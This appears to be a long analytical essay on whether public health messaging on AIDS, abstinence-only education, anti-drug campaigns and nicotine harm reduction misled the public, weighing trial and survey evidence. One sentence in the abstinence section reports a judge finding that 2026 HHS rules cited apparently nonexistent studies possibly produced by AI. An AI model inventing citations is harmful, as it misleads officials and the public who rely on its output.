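Federal spending on AIDS prevention rose from $136 million in 1987 to $304 million in 1988 and $584 million in 1996. Spending on medical research on AIDS rose from $341 million to $655 million between 1987 and 1988. The Journal suggests that the campaign helped to win this money. It may have, but the first advertisements aired just as the 1988 budget year began, and reported cases had more than doubled since June 1986, which would have pushed spending up anyway.

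Much of the prevention money went to people who were unlikely to have the virus. Of the 2.4 million tests at government-funded sites in 1994, only 13% were for gay or bisexual men or people who injected drugs. The CDC spent $136 million of its $589 million prevention budget on testing in 1995. In California, men who had sex with men accounted for 85% of cases, but programmes for them received 9% of the state's prevention money between 1989 and 1992. Women's share rose from 13% to 29% over the same years, while the infection rate among women of childbearing age stayed below 0.1%.

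The brochure seems to have sent some of these people to be tested. Davis reports that attendance at counselling and testing clinics rose 83% in June 1988 compared with the previous five months, and that visits by people with no known risk rose more than 800%. But about half the states that supplied figures saw no change, and the clinics were not a random sample. Davis says it was unclear whether a large response meant the brochure had raised awareness or caused unwarranted fear.

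James Kahn, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, used a model to estimate that spending $1 million over five years in a high-risk population would prevent 150 infections, compared with two or three in a low-risk one. RAND's *Cost-Effective Allocation of Government Funds for Preventing HIV* similarly estimated that one-to-one counselling and testing for a million people would cost $74 million and prevent 700 infections a year, while a single outreach programme run by gay men for their own communities could prevent nearly 9,000.

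The case for the general message therefore depends on how much extra money it raised and where that money went. Suppose the alternative was spending the whole 1987 budget on high-risk groups. The 1996 budget was 4.3 times as large, so, ignoring inflation, about 23% of it would have had to reach those groups to do as much good. The shares in the testing and California figures are lower, though they cover only part of the spending, and the 9% leaves out drug users. But Congress was never likely to fund a fully targeted programme, and the true alternative may have been a small budget with Helms's restrictions attached.

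There is also evidence that the Journal overstated the neglect. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effectiveness of AIDS Prevention Efforts*, written for Congress, describes gay and bisexual men who were not from ethnic minorities as the group that AIDS prevention focused on most intensely. Both accounts could be right if gay organisations and local health departments did much of the work that federal money did not pay for.

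Stigma did fall between July 1987 and July 1990. The share of Americans willing to work alongside someone with AIDS rose from 38% to 62%, and the share willing to send their child to school with a child who had it rose from 38% to 59%. Woods and colleagues credit the campaign with part of the general improvement in attitudes, but the polls have no comparison group, so they cannot separate the campaign's effect from that of three years of news coverage. The campaign's first phase also taught, accurately, that AIDS does not spread through casual contact, and that message alone could have reduced the fear of colleagues and classmates with the disease.

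### The defence from uncertainty

Officials could not rule out a wider epidemic. *Heterosexual transmission of HIV* (1988) estimated that about 80% of cases in Africa came from heterosexual sex. People took more than seven years on average to develop AIDS after infection, so the cases of 1987 mostly reflected how the virus had spread around 1980. In 1986 the Public Health Service wrote that it had too little information to predict heterosexual spread, though it thought increases were likely. In Britain, Wells's *HIV and AIDS* (1988) judged the data too poor for forecasts beyond the very short term.

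False reassurance was also dangerous. In December 1985, a cover story in the magazine Discover told heterosexuals that they were "virtually risk free", which was untrue for the partners of people who injected drugs. Helene Gayle, who ran AIDS prevention at the CDC in 1996, defended the original decision by recalling how much fear and confusion there had been. She said the agency needed to build a base of understanding first.

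This defence justifies warning everyone that AIDS might spread, but not hiding how the people in the advertisements had caught it. The CDC could have told viewers that the virus was concentrated among gay men and people who shared needles, that it was passing to their partners, and that nobody knew how much further it would spread. Some of its scientists wanted something like this. Harold Jaffe, then its head of epidemiology, publicly criticised the "everyone" message and called for help to go to those who most needed it.

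The uncertainty also shrank while the message stayed much the same. HIV rates among military applicants had been stable for two years by late 1987, although the CDC cautioned that infected people might have stopped applying. Heterosexual cases rose 27% between 1988 and 1989, faster than any other category, according to a report from about 1990 republished by SIECUS (2024), a sex-education organisation. But these were people whose partners were at risk for HIV, and the number of cases had been small to begin with. By 1996 unpublished CDC research had concluded that prevention would work best if it targeted people who injected drugs, young gay and bisexual men, and crack smokers with many partners, but the agency's campaign at the time still addressed young adults in general.

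### How much trust it cost

There is very little evidence that the campaign reduced the public's trust in the CDC. Nobody appears to have surveyed trust in the agency just before and just after the Journal's story, and the approval figures from the time are good. In one national poll about the 1988 brochure, 85% of people thought it a good use of government money and 2% were offended. Many people in the brochure's focus groups did not trust the government, but most of them could not yet have known of any exaggeration.

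The exposure was also gradual. The journalist Michael Fumento made the same accusation in *Commentary* in November 1987, weeks after the campaign began, and the Washington Examiner's *Not Giving Credit Where It's Due* (1996) criticized the Journal for making it nine years late. George Annas, a medical ethicist at Boston University, told the Journal that once people start to mistrust health officials, they take a long time to believe them again, but this was a prediction and he offered no measurements.

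The closest thing to documented evidence of lost trust is a 1996 article in the AFA Journal, the magazine of the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group. *Government lied to us about AIDS* presented the Wall Street Journal's findings and a dispute over the risks of passive smoking as examples of government deceit. Critics of noble lies fear that one exposed exaggeration will discredit unrelated advice in this way. But the association's readers probably already had little faith in the CDC's advice about sex.

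## Abstinence-only sex education and anti-drug campaigns

The Helms amendment of 1987 required federally funded AIDS education to stress abstinence. In 1996 Congress defined abstinence education in law and funded lessons that met the definition. Police officers were already teaching children across the country to refuse drugs, and in 1998 the government began a large anti-drug advertising campaign. Teenagers could check what adults told them about sex and marijuana, because many would soon try both or had friends who already had, whereas few people who saw the CDC's AIDS advertisements could have checked the message against their own lives.

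### What the law required teachers to say

The definition was part of that year's welfare reform act. From 1998 the federal government offered states $50 million a year for abstinence education, and states had to add three dollars for every four they received, bringing the total to $87.5 million. *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, an evaluation for the Department of Health and Human Services, lists the definition's eight points, lettered A to H. A programme's "exclusive purpose" had to be teaching the benefits of abstaining, which ruled out explaining how to use a condom. Teachers had to present abstinence outside marriage as "the expected standard" for all school-age children. Point E required them to teach that sex outside marriage "is likely to have harmful psychological and physical effects".

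Some of these points are moral positions. Ron Haskins and Carol Statuto Bevan, who worked for Congress on the law, explained in 1997 that the law's standard clashed with what many communities practised, and that Congress meant to change those communities. Point C, that abstinence is the only certain way to avoid pregnancy and sexually transmitted disease, is true. Point E is a claim about cause and effect, and Congress made it compulsory without showing it was true. Lawrence Finer of the Guttmacher Institute later estimated that 95% of Americans had had sex before marriage by the age of 44. Most parents of children in these classes had therefore done what the teacher described as likely to be harmful.

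Under George W. Bush, a second, larger programme paid community groups directly, and federal spending on abstinence education rose from $80 million in 2001 to nearly $170 million for 2005. Several million children had taken part since 1999, according to HeraldNet's *Study faults abstinence-only programs*.

### Condoms in the curricula

In December 2004 the staff of Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman from California and a critic of the policy, reviewed 13 of the most popular abstinence-only curricula and found false or misleading statements in 11. *Abstinence-Only Curricula Misleading, Report Says* (Honawar, 2004) reported that students were learning that touching another person's genitals could cause pregnancy. One curriculum stated that 5 to 10% of women can never become pregnant again after a legal abortion, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Abstinence-Only Sex Education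 Curriculum*, obstetricians learn that an elective abortion does not alter fertility.

The claims about condoms are harder to judge without knowing that researchers measure contraceptive failure as the share of couples who become pregnant in their first year of using a method. The *perfect-use* rate covers couples who use the method correctly every time. The *typical-use* rate covers everyone who names it as their method, including those who sometimes don't use it. *Contraceptive Technology*, the standard American handbook, gives rates of 2% and 13% for condoms, compared with 85% for couples who use no contraception. These are annual risks, so a couple with a 13% risk who have sex 100 times a year have a risk of about 1 in 700 each time.

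One curriculum told students that 14% of women who use condoms "scrupulously" become pregnant within a year. That was roughly the typical-use rate at the time, which includes couples who use condoms incorrectly or inconsistently, and it was about seven times the rate for careful users.

A second curriculum stated that condoms fail to prevent HIV about 31% of the time in heterosexual sex. The number came from a 1993 analysis by Susan Weller, which estimated that condoms cut infections by 69%. Government scientists had criticised that analysis. Weller's 2002 review with Karen Davis-Beaty covered couples in which one partner had HIV. Each year, about 1.1 of every 100 uninfected partners caught it if the couple always used condoms, compared with about 5.8 if they never did, a reduction of 80%. Even the 1993 estimate would not have justified the curriculum's claim. For the same couples, it implies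 about 1.8 infections per 100 a year, whereas a student told that condoms fail 31% of the time would expect about one in three.

A third curriculum described the claim that condoms help prevent the spread of sexually transmitted diseases as "not supported by the data", according to the Center for Effective Government's *The Faulty Science of Abstinence-Only Education*. This description had a real source, a 2001 report by a National Institutes of Health panel. The panel found good enough evidence to show that condoms protect against HIV, and against gonorrhoea in men, but not against several other diseases. It added that a lack of good studies did not show condoms were useless. The curriculum presented this gap in the research as a finding and ignored the diseases for which the evidence was good.

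Supporters of the programmes rejected the review. In *Waxman Report Is Riddled with Errors and Inaccuracies*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Pardue (2004) wrote that Waxman wanted to discredit the abstinence message. President Bush had said of abstinence that June, "It works every time", according to ABC News' *Government-Funded Sex Ed Spreads False Info, Critics Say* (2004). That is a perfect-use rate, which applies to people who do abstain, but the curricula were giving students typical-use rates for condoms. A fair comparison would use a typical-use rate for abstinence too, which would include people who intend to abstain and don't.

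### The Mathematica trial

Congress had ordered a scientific evaluation in 1997, and HHS released the results in April 2007. Researchers at Mathematica, a policy research firm, studied four programmes, in Virginia, Miami, Milwaukee and rural Mississippi. They randomly assigned children to be offered the programme or to a control group. All four were intensive, with more than 50 hours of contact, and in Milwaukee children could attend every school day for up to four years. The researchers surveyed 2,057 participants four to six years after they joined the study, at an average age of about sixteen and a half.

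| What young people reported | Programme group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Had never had sex | 49% | 49% |
| Had sex in the past year without always using a condom | 21% | 21% |
| Thought condoms never prevent pregnancy | 3% | 3% |
| Thought condoms never prevent HIV | 21% | 17% |
| Thought condoms never prevent chlamydia and gonorrhoea | 20% | 14% |
| Thought condoms never prevent herpes and HPV | 23% | 15% |
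| Thought the pill never prevents HIV (correct) | 73% | 69% |

The programmes did not delay sex. Among those who had started, the average age at first intercourse was 14.9 in both groups. The programmes also did not lead to more unprotected sex, which critics had feared. They did have a lasting effect on beliefs about condoms and disease. Years after the last lesson, the groups differed by 4 to 8 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

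Students also became more likely to say, correctly, that the pill does not prevent disease. They may have learned that contraception in general does not protect against infection and applied this to condoms too. Many students in both groups were badly informed. Only 38% of the control group knew that condoms usually prevent HIV.

The trial covered only four of the more than 700 programmes receiving the money, according to HHS's *Report Released on Four Title V Abstinence Education Programs* (2007). The four taught children in primary and middle school, long before most of them were having sex. The researchers could not rule out modest effects at a single site. In Miami, for example, 48% of the programme group had abstained in the past year, compared with 43% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

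A later trial suggests that the abstinence message itself was not the problem. John Jemmott, Loretta Jemmott and Geoffrey Fong (2010) randomly assigned 662 African American children in Philadelphia, mostly aged 12, to short courses. Two years later, about a third of those in an abstinence-only course had had sex, compared with nearly half of a control group taught about general health. The abstinence course would not have qualified for the federal money. It encouraged children to wait until they were ready, rather than until marriage, and told teachers not to disparage condoms.

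### Virginity pledges

From 1993, a movement that began among Southern Baptists asked teenagers to pledge publicly not to have sex before marriage, and some federally funded programmes used such pledges. In 2001 Peter Bearman and Hannah Brückner analysed a large national survey of adolescents and found that pledgers started having sex about 18 months later than others on average. The delay depended on pledging being somewhat uncommon at the teenager's school, which suggests that the pledge worked by marking out a group. Pledgers who broke the promise were about a third less likely to use contraception the first time. Of the pledgers who had had intercourse by their early twenties, 88% had done so before marriage. Pledgers had sexually transmitted infections at about the same rate as everyone else.

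Teenagers who take a pledge are more religious and more wary of sex to begin with, which could explain the delay. *Patient Teenagers?* (Rosenbaum, 2009) therefore matched 289 pledgers from the same survey with 645 non-pledgers who had given similar answers to more than 100 questions before anyone pledged. Five years later, the two groups were equally likely to have had sex before marriage. The pledgers were less likely to have used condoms or other birth control, and 82% of them denied ever having taken a pledge. Matching cannot remove every difference, so the result on contraception is less secure than Mathematica's finding of no effect. But the slogan that abstinence works every time omits that the pledge clearly fails often in ordinary use.

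### Federal funding in 2025 and 2026

The programme continued after the 2007 results. In 2010 Congress created two new funding streams that allowed teaching about contraception, and it later renamed the 1996 grants "sexual risk avoidance education". According to KFF's *Sex Education Programs* (2025), the abstinence streams received $110 million in 2024, or 38% of the main federal money for preventing teenage pregnancy, and their funding had more than doubled in a decade. Under the U.S. Code's *Sexual risk avoidance education* section, the state grants now run only to 31 December 2026.

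Grant holders now face stricter rules on accuracy. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that HHS was doing too little to check the materials. Since 2011 a contractor has reviewed curricula for medical accuracy, and state grant holders must by law give accurate information about condoms. GAO's *Sexual Health Education* (2026) reports that the programmes reached almost 325,000 young people in 2024. GAO searched a decade of research and found one peer-reviewed study of their effects, in 12 mostly rural middle schools. Students who took the lessons were less likely to have had sex three months later, but Mathematica's study followed students for much longer.

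The argument has since moved to the other funding source, the $101 million Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. In June 2026 HHS required new applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how a healthy body works. It also cancelled 53 of the programme's 67 existing grants (South Seattle Emerald, *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, 2026). The cancelled grants had $143 million left to be paid (Lieberman and Langreo, *School Pregnancy Prevention Efforts Shut Down as Trump Emphasizes Abstinence*, 2026).

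In August, Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new conditions while a lawsuit continues. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he wrote that programmes teaching only abstinence do not delay sex or reduce pregnancy, "at least as a general matter", and noted that HHS had not rebutted the evidence. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that he also found the new rules cited studies that appear not to exist and may be the work of AI. The ruling did not restore the cancelled grants, because Cooper thought that question probably belonged to another court (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*).

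### D.A.R.E.

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983 as a joint project of the police and the school district. A uniformed officer came to a class of ten- to twelve-year-olds once a week for 17 weeks, taught them about the effects of drugs, and had them practise refusing. Most American school districts eventually adopted it.

Researchers started to evaluate the programme within a few years. Susan Ennett and colleagues (1994) combined eight evaluations that compared D.A.R.E. pupils with others soon after the course. D.A.R.E. pupils knew more about drugs, by 0.42 of a standard deviation, but the effect on drug use was only 0.06. With an effect that small, about 52% of D.A.R.E. pupils would score below the control group's median for drug use.

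The longest follow-up was in Lexington, Kentucky, where 23 primary schools received D.A.R.E. and eight kept their ordinary drug education. Donald Lynam and colleagues (1999) traced 1,002 pupils at the age of 20 and found no difference in their use of tobacco, alcohol, marijuana or other illegal drugs. Because the comparison schools also taught about drugs, the study shows that D.A.R.E. was no better than the usual lessons, not that it had no effect. Dennis Rosenbaum and Gordon Hanson (1998) followed about 1,800 students in Illinois for six years and also found no lasting benefit overall. Suburban students who had taken D.A.R.E. used slightly more drugs than those who had not. The program may have caused this difference, but the finding comes from one subgroup in one study.

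### The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign

Congress gave the White House drug office nearly $1 billion for anti-drug advertising between 1998 and 2004. Robert Hornik and colleagues evaluated the campaign in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (2008), using four rounds of interviews with a national sample of young people. About 94% recalled seeing at least one advertisement a month, and the typical young person saw two or three a week.

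The evaluation found no sign that the advertisements reduced marijuana use. In some analyses, young people who reported seeing more of them at one interview were more inclined to use marijuana, or more likely to have started, by a later one. Because the campaign was national, there was no unexposed group, so the researchers compared people who recalled more advertisements with people who recalled fewer and adjusted for other differences between them. The evidence of harm is therefore only suggestive, but the finding of no benefit is much firmer because it held across most of the analyses. GAO reviewed the evaluation in 2006 and advised Congress to limit the campaign's funding until the drug office could show that the campaign worked.

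Hornik's team offered an explanation for why the advertisements might have backfired. Young people who saw more of them came to believe that more of their peers used marijuana, and those who believed this were more likely to start. An advertisement that urges teenagers to resist pressure from friends also implies that their friends are smoking. Officials in the AIDS campaign wanted viewers to draw a conclusion that the words did not state, but here the implied message was unintended.

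### Whether anyone lost credibility

Critics of anti-drug campaigns often argue that a teenager who tries marijuana and comes to no harm will stop believing adults about heroin. This fear is reasonable, and similar to one about nicotine warnings. But a lesson can also fail because students believe it and don't change their behavior.

The Mathematica results suggest that students did not stop believing the lessons, at least on condoms. Some students adopted the lessons' low opinion of condoms and still held it as much as six years later, which would not have happened if they had distrusted their teachers. The harm in this case came from students trusting lessons they should not have trusted. On D.A.R.E., Ennett and colleagues found that pupils thought slightly better of the police straight after the course, though this does not show what they thought at seventeen.

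Some evidence, however, suggests that young people discount messages they find unrealistic. Joel Brown and colleagues interviewed groups of Californian students about drug education in the 1990s. Older students said that lessons treating any use as dangerous did not match what they saw around them, and some discounted the lessons as a result. Such interviews can show that this reaction exists, but not how common it is or whether it extends to other advice. Martin Fishbein and colleagues (2002) showed 30 anti-drug advertisements to more than 3,600 students, who rated 16 of them as more effective than a control programme and six as less effective. The students gave higher ratings to the advertisements they found realistic, but these ratings do not show how the students behaved afterwards.

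The evaluations are good evidence that these programmes mostly failed to change behaviour. The evidence that they also damaged anyone's credibility is much weaker and comes largely from interviews.

### Authors who believed what they taught

If a noble lie requires a speaker who expects to mislead, most of the abstinence curricula probably don't qualify. The people who wrote them defended them publicly under their own names. SIECUS's *Representative Waxman's Report Reveals Dangerous Flaws with Abstinence-Only-Until-Marriage Programs* lists "Critics of Abstinence Education Misguided", a newspaper article that Bruce Cook, the founder of one of the best-known curricula, published a week after the review. Valerie Huber, who became a senior official at HHS in 2017 and helped to end more than 80 pregnancy prevention grants, had previously run an organisation that promoted abstinence. These people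 were sure that sex before marriage was harmful and accepted weak evidence that supported their view, rather than privately thinking condoms worked well and hiding it. This is close to what Brown and de Barra call wishful speaking.

Sincerity doesn't excuse all of these claims. Anyone who copied a condom failure rate from a reference book would have seen the perfect-use rate beside it. Attributing the higher, typical-use rate to "scrupulous" users was careless at best, and if the author understood the difference, it was a lie told for the children's good. No known memo or later admission settles which it was. The studies that HHS cited in 2026 raise a similar problem. An official who passes on an invented reference may believe the study exists, but is still at fault for not checking.

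Congress deliberately and openly left contraception out of the lessons. The statute defined their exclusive purpose as teaching the benefits of abstinence. Any parent or journalist could read that definition, but the children in the classroom did not know what their teachers had to leave out.

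## Nicotine: what smokers were told about less harmful products

Nicotine keeps people smoking, but the other components of tobacco smoke do most of the damage. In 2025, however, 61% of British adults thought that half or more of the health risk of smoking came from nicotine, according to *Use of Vapes Among Adults in Great Britain 2026*, a report by the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH). A smoker can avoid most of the risk by getting nicotine without smoke, from snus (moist tobacco held under the lip), a vape or e-cigarette (which heats a liquid into an aerosol), or a pouch that contains nicotine but no tobacco leaf.

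Harm reduction would mean telling smokers that some nicotine products are less harmful than cigarettes. But teenagers would hear this too, and some who would never have smoked might take up a product because officials had called it safer. For decades American health agencies mostly told the public that no tobacco product was safe, which is true, and much less often explained how the products compared.

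### Where "not a safe alternative" came from

In the early 1980s U.S. Tobacco ran a $30 million campaign for Skoal Bandits, small pouches of moist snuff, with the slogan "Take a pouch instead of a puff". Lynn Kozlowski, a public health researcher at the University at Buffalo, tells the story in *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*. In February 1984 a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader petitioned the Federal Trade Commission for warning labels, arguing that the slogan implied the pouches were a safe alternative to smoking. New York's attorney general made a similar complaint, and by May the company had agreed to stop. It had already planned to give away tote bags at Yankee Stadium, so it put a sticker on each bag denying the slogan's apparent meaning.

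By January 1986 more than two dozen states had passed laws requiring warnings on smokeless tobacco. Many of the warnings mentioned addiction and some mentioned mouth cancer, but none compared the product with cigarettes. The phrase "not a safe alternative to cigarettes" was added to the labels at the cigarette industry's urging, Kozlowski told the University at Buffalo (2018). Cigarette companies disliked Skoal's advertising and feared that officials would declare cigarettes addictive next. Health authorities also disliked the advertising, so the label served both public health and the cigarette companies' sales.

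The label is accurate, since smokeless tobacco does cause disease. But "not safe" doesn't tell smokers whether a product is *safer* than what they use now, which many of them want to know. Kozlowski cites studies in which some people took the label to mean that smokeless tobacco was just as harmful as cigarettes. Yet he and David Sweanor of the University of Ottawa point to research that estimates it is more than 90% less harmful, according to University at Buffalo's *‘Smokeless Doesn’t Mean Harmless’ campaign may be doing more harm, researchers argue* (2017). They add that the public already knew smokeless tobacco was harmful but had no idea how much worse cigarettes were.

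The National Institute on Aging went further than the label. It told readers that some people thought smokeless tobacco, pipes and cigars were safer than cigarettes, but that "They are not." This was false for smokeless tobacco, and the institute agreed to change the statement after a formal complaint under federal rules on the quality of government information.

### Whether smokers have a right to know

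Kozlowski and a colleague argued in the 2000s that people have a right to information relevant to their health, whatever officials expect them to do with it. They compared the message that there is "no safe tobacco product" to a warning that there is no safe car, which would not help anyone choose one. Philip Morris had used the same message in its television advertisements. The message allowed the company to agree with the government without telling smokers of "light" cigarettes that they had probably gained nothing by switching.

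When Kozlowski and his coauthor submitted their paper, two anonymous reviewers argued that untruthful messages about smokeless tobacco could be justified because the truth might harm public health. They feared that it would keep smokers from quitting tobacco altogether, recruit adolescents, and raise the total number of users. Kozlowski's critics were at least sometimes willing to defend a noble lie as a lie, which the nutritionists and the people who wrote abstinence curricula never did. But the two reviewers did not speak for an agency, and nobody knows how many officials agreed with them.

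How much harm the truth could do depends partly on how risky the product is and how many newcomers it attracts for each smoker who switches. If a product carries 5% of the risk of smoking, a smoker who switches completely avoids 95 of 100 units of harm, and a newcomer who would otherwise have used nothing takes on 5, so 19 newcomers would cancel out one switch. At 20% of the risk, it would take only four. It would also take fewer newcomers if the product led some of them to cigarettes. At 5% of the risk, if one newcomer in ten went on to smoke, the average newcomer would take on 14.5 units (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100), and about seven newcomers would cancel out one switch.

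British figures are well on the favourable side of this. ASH estimates that 3.3 million adults who vape used to smoke and 400,000 never did, though some of the ex-smokers would have quit anyway. Another 1.7 million vape and still smoke, and they may gain little from vaping. American officials had more reason to worry about young people. In 2019, 27.5% of high school students said they used e-cigarettes, according to the National Cancer Institute's *HINTS Brief 42*.

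Kozlowski doesn't think the right to know should depend on this calculation. He accepts that a government may tax, restrict or even ban a product to protect the young, as long as it gives honest reasons. He points out that quarantine also overrides people's choices but does not deceive them. Another problem with the reviewers' position is that it misleads adult smokers in order to protect teenagers.

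### "95% less harmful"

English officials took the opposite approach. In August 2015 Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, released an evidence review under the headline "E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco". The BBC repeated the figure without "around", which the Lancet complained about in an editorial (reposted by SEATCA, a tobacco-control alliance, as *E-cigarettes*).

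The figure came mainly from a 2014 paper by the psychiatrist David Nutt and colleagues, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Did Public Health England get it right over e-cigarettes?*. They used multi-criteria decision analysis, in which experts score each product on a list of harms, decide how much each harm should count, and add up the results. Critics quoted in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Evidence underpinning e-cigarette recommendations questioned* objected that the scores came from a single meeting of 12 people. Several were known champions of e-cigarettes, and the sponsors included companies with links to the tobacco industry.

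O'Dowd (2015), in *Leading journal questions Public Health England's stance on e-cigarettes*, reported that The Lancet called this an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation". The journal also noted that Nutt's team had accepted that their method was weak (the editorial's opening is in Wired-Gov's *E-cigarettes* (2015)). PHE told The Grocer that it had commissioned and paid for the review from independent academics, but the critics' complaint concerned the older paper that supplied the review's headline. Nutt's group defended their work as the soundest assessment available, and said they preferred to describe smoking as 20 times as harmful to the user as vaping.

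The number was an informed guess, but PHE presented it much like a measurement. Nobody had followed vapers for the decades needed to count their cancers. Still, British health bodies hardly disputed that vaping was less harmful than smoking. In the RCP's *Joint statement from public health bodies*, they agreed that e-cigarettes were "significantly less harmful than smoking" and called for more study of long-term effects. PHE would have lost very little by using that wording.

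For smokers, overstating how much safer vaping is than smoking was probably a smaller error than hiding the difference. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day should make the same choice whether vaping carries 5% or 20% of the risk of smoking, but might choose differently if told the risks are equal. These percentages don't help a teenager who has never smoked, because they don't show how harmful vaping is compared with doing neither.

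### The lung injuries of 2019

In the summer of 2019, American doctors began reporting severe lung injuries in people who vaped. By February 2020, the CDC had counted 2,807 hospitalizations and 68 deaths. Researchers now attribute the outbreak mainly to vitamin E acetate. Some illicit sellers added it to vapes containing THC, the psychoactive compound in cannabis, but makers of nicotine vapes did not use it.

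The cause took time to establish. *Media Reports and Knowledge of e-Cigarette or Vaping Use-Associated Lung Injury* gives the order of events. The first reports came in July. In early September the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and New York State's health department announced that they had found the additive in nearly all the cannabis vapes that patients had handed in. The CDC first pointed to black-market THC products in late September. Meanwhile, the CDC had named the illness "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury", or EVALI, a name that remained in use.

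The CDC did have a reason for caution. Of 2,022 patients whose drug use was known, 82% reported vaping THC, but 14% said they had vaped only nicotine. Its January 2020 update, *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury*, offers three explanations for these nicotine-only reports. Some patients may have concealed or not known what they had used, some may not have had the illness, and some may have been telling the truth. But Britain, where about 3.6 million adults vaped in 2019, reported only two possible cases, both after synthetic cannabis use. If ordinary nicotine vaping had been the cause, British doctors should have seen many more, although Britain has stricter rules on what vapes may contain.

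A broad warning made sense in August, when nobody knew the cause, but less so by the winter. In January 2020, three-quarters of the 24 state health department websites examined in *Analysis of state portrayals of the risks of e-cigarette use* still did not present THC products as the main cause of the outbreak. The press had reinforced the first impression, since 62% of American news articles about e-cigarettes in 2019 mentioned the outbreak, according to *Exposure to Negative News Stories About Vaping, and Harm Perceptions of Vaping*.

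This looks more like slow correction than a lie. No known document shows that CDC officials kept the name to put people off nicotine vapes, though it probably had that effect.

### What people now believe

ASH has asked British adults who have heard of vapes to compare their harm with that of cigarettes every year since 2013.

| Year | All adults: as harmful or more | All adults: less harmful | Smokers: as harmful or more | Smokers: less harmful |
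|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 15% | 51% | 10% | 60% |
| 2019 | 26% | 45% | 22% | 48% |
| 2020 | 37% | 39% | 34% | 39% |
| 2022 | 33% | 42% | 32% | 42% |
| 2025 | 56% | 28% | 53% | 29% |
| 2026 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 29% |

Most of the others said they did not know. ASH changed its wording from "regular" to "tobacco" cigarettes in 2024, but it tested both wordings that year and got very similar answers. In 2026, 52% of respondents who worked in health and social care also thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

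The American lung injuries explain only part of this. *Trends in Harm Perceptions of E-Cigarettes vs Cigarettes Among Adults Who Smoke* (Jackson, Tattan-Birch and colleagues, 2024) draws on monthly surveys of 28,393 smokers in England. The share who thought vapes less harmful dropped sharply in late 2019, to 25%, and recovered by the end of 2020. It fell again from 2021, as teenagers took up disposable vapes and newspapers covered the risks to young people. By June 2023 it was 27%, compared with 44% in late 2014.

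Official statements seem to have had little influence on British opinion. The share of adults who thought vapes were less harmful than smoking fell from 52% in ASH's 2015 survey, before PHE's headline, to 45% in its 2016 survey, after it. The government later paid for a scheme to give smokers vapes, and accurate beliefs became even less common.

American beliefs moved the same way. *Association of Vaping-related Events with Relative Harm Perceptions of E-cigarettes* (Wu, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who thought vapes more harmful than cigarettes rose from 2.8% in 2012 to 30.4% in 2022, while the share who thought them less harmful fell from 50.7% to 16.7%. The National Cancer Institute puts the 2012 "less harmful" share at nearly 40%, probably because it counts people who had no opinion. Beliefs shifted after the lung injuries and after the FDA extended its youth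 campaign, The Real Cost, to e-cigarettes in 2018. Because these events came about a year apart and the survey runs at intervals, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Experts disagree about whether the trend is a mistake. Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher who wrote an editorial on an earlier round of the same survey, said that people who increasingly saw e-cigarettes as dangerous had "an accurate perception" (quoted in OrthoAtlanta's *More Americans Now Think Vaping Is Harmful*). An official who shared that view and warned the public off vaping would not be lying. But Glantz's point does much less to support the belief that vaping is worse than smoking than it does to support growing concern about vaping.

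### Vaping as a way to quit

Smokers who hold that belief may pass up an effective way to quit. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025) is the latest review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical trials. Nine randomised trials, with 2,703 participants, compared nicotine vapes with nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. About 9 in 100 smokers given vapes had quit six months or more later, compared with 6 in 100 given replacement therapy, and the reviewers rate the evidence for this difference as highly certain. Most people who try vaping still keep smoking. The reviewers detected no serious harm from nicotine vapes, but they want longer and larger trials before judging safety. The review does not test the 95% figure.

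Smokers' beliefs about harm are associated with what they later do. *Interventions to change vaping harm perceptions* reviews 25 articles on adults followed over time. In one American study it covers, smokers who thought vaping was less harmful than smoking were more likely to switch to it completely over about two years. People who had already switched within the past year were more likely to relapse if they thought vaping was equally or more harmful.

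Single surveys give more striking figures, but these are harder to interpret. Among people ASH surveyed who had used a particular method to try to give up vaping, 33% of those who thought vaping more harmful than smoking had used cigarettes, compared with 14% of those who thought it less harmful. *Predictors of e-cigarette discontinuation among a US national cross-sectional sample of adults*, based on a 2023 survey, found that smokers who saw vapes as more harmful had three times the odds of having given up vaping. However, people who dislike vaping or have gone back to cigarettes may decide afterwards that vaping is more harmful, to justify themselves.

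### The FDA's decisions in 2026

In May this year the FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured vapes, made by Glas. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes an internal memo showing that smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely over three months, but that the mango and blueberry flavours did not do significantly better than tobacco. The agency had previously required sweet flavours to show an added benefit for adults, but waived this because users have to unlock each device, which it thought would keep young people away.

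On 30 June the FDA (2026) allowed 20 ZYN nicotine pouches to carry the claim that using them "instead of cigarettes" lowers the risk of lung cancer, emphysema, chronic bronchitis, heart disease, stroke and mouth cancer. No nicotine pouch had received such permission before. Scientists generally agree that the claim is accurate, according to Axios' *FDA allows ZYN to sell pouches on health benefits* (2026).

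Besides checking that the claim was accurate, the FDA had to find that consumers understood it and that the marketing would benefit the population as a whole. It can withdraw permission if many more young people take up the pouches. Companies may therefore tell smokers a truth about relative risk only while the consequences stay good. This is close to the position of Kozlowski's reviewers, except that the FDA applies it in public. In the same announcement, the FDA repeats that there is "no safe tobacco product" and advises adults that switching "may reduce exposure" to harmful chemicals, so the manufacturer can now state the comparison more bluntly on its packets than the agency does.

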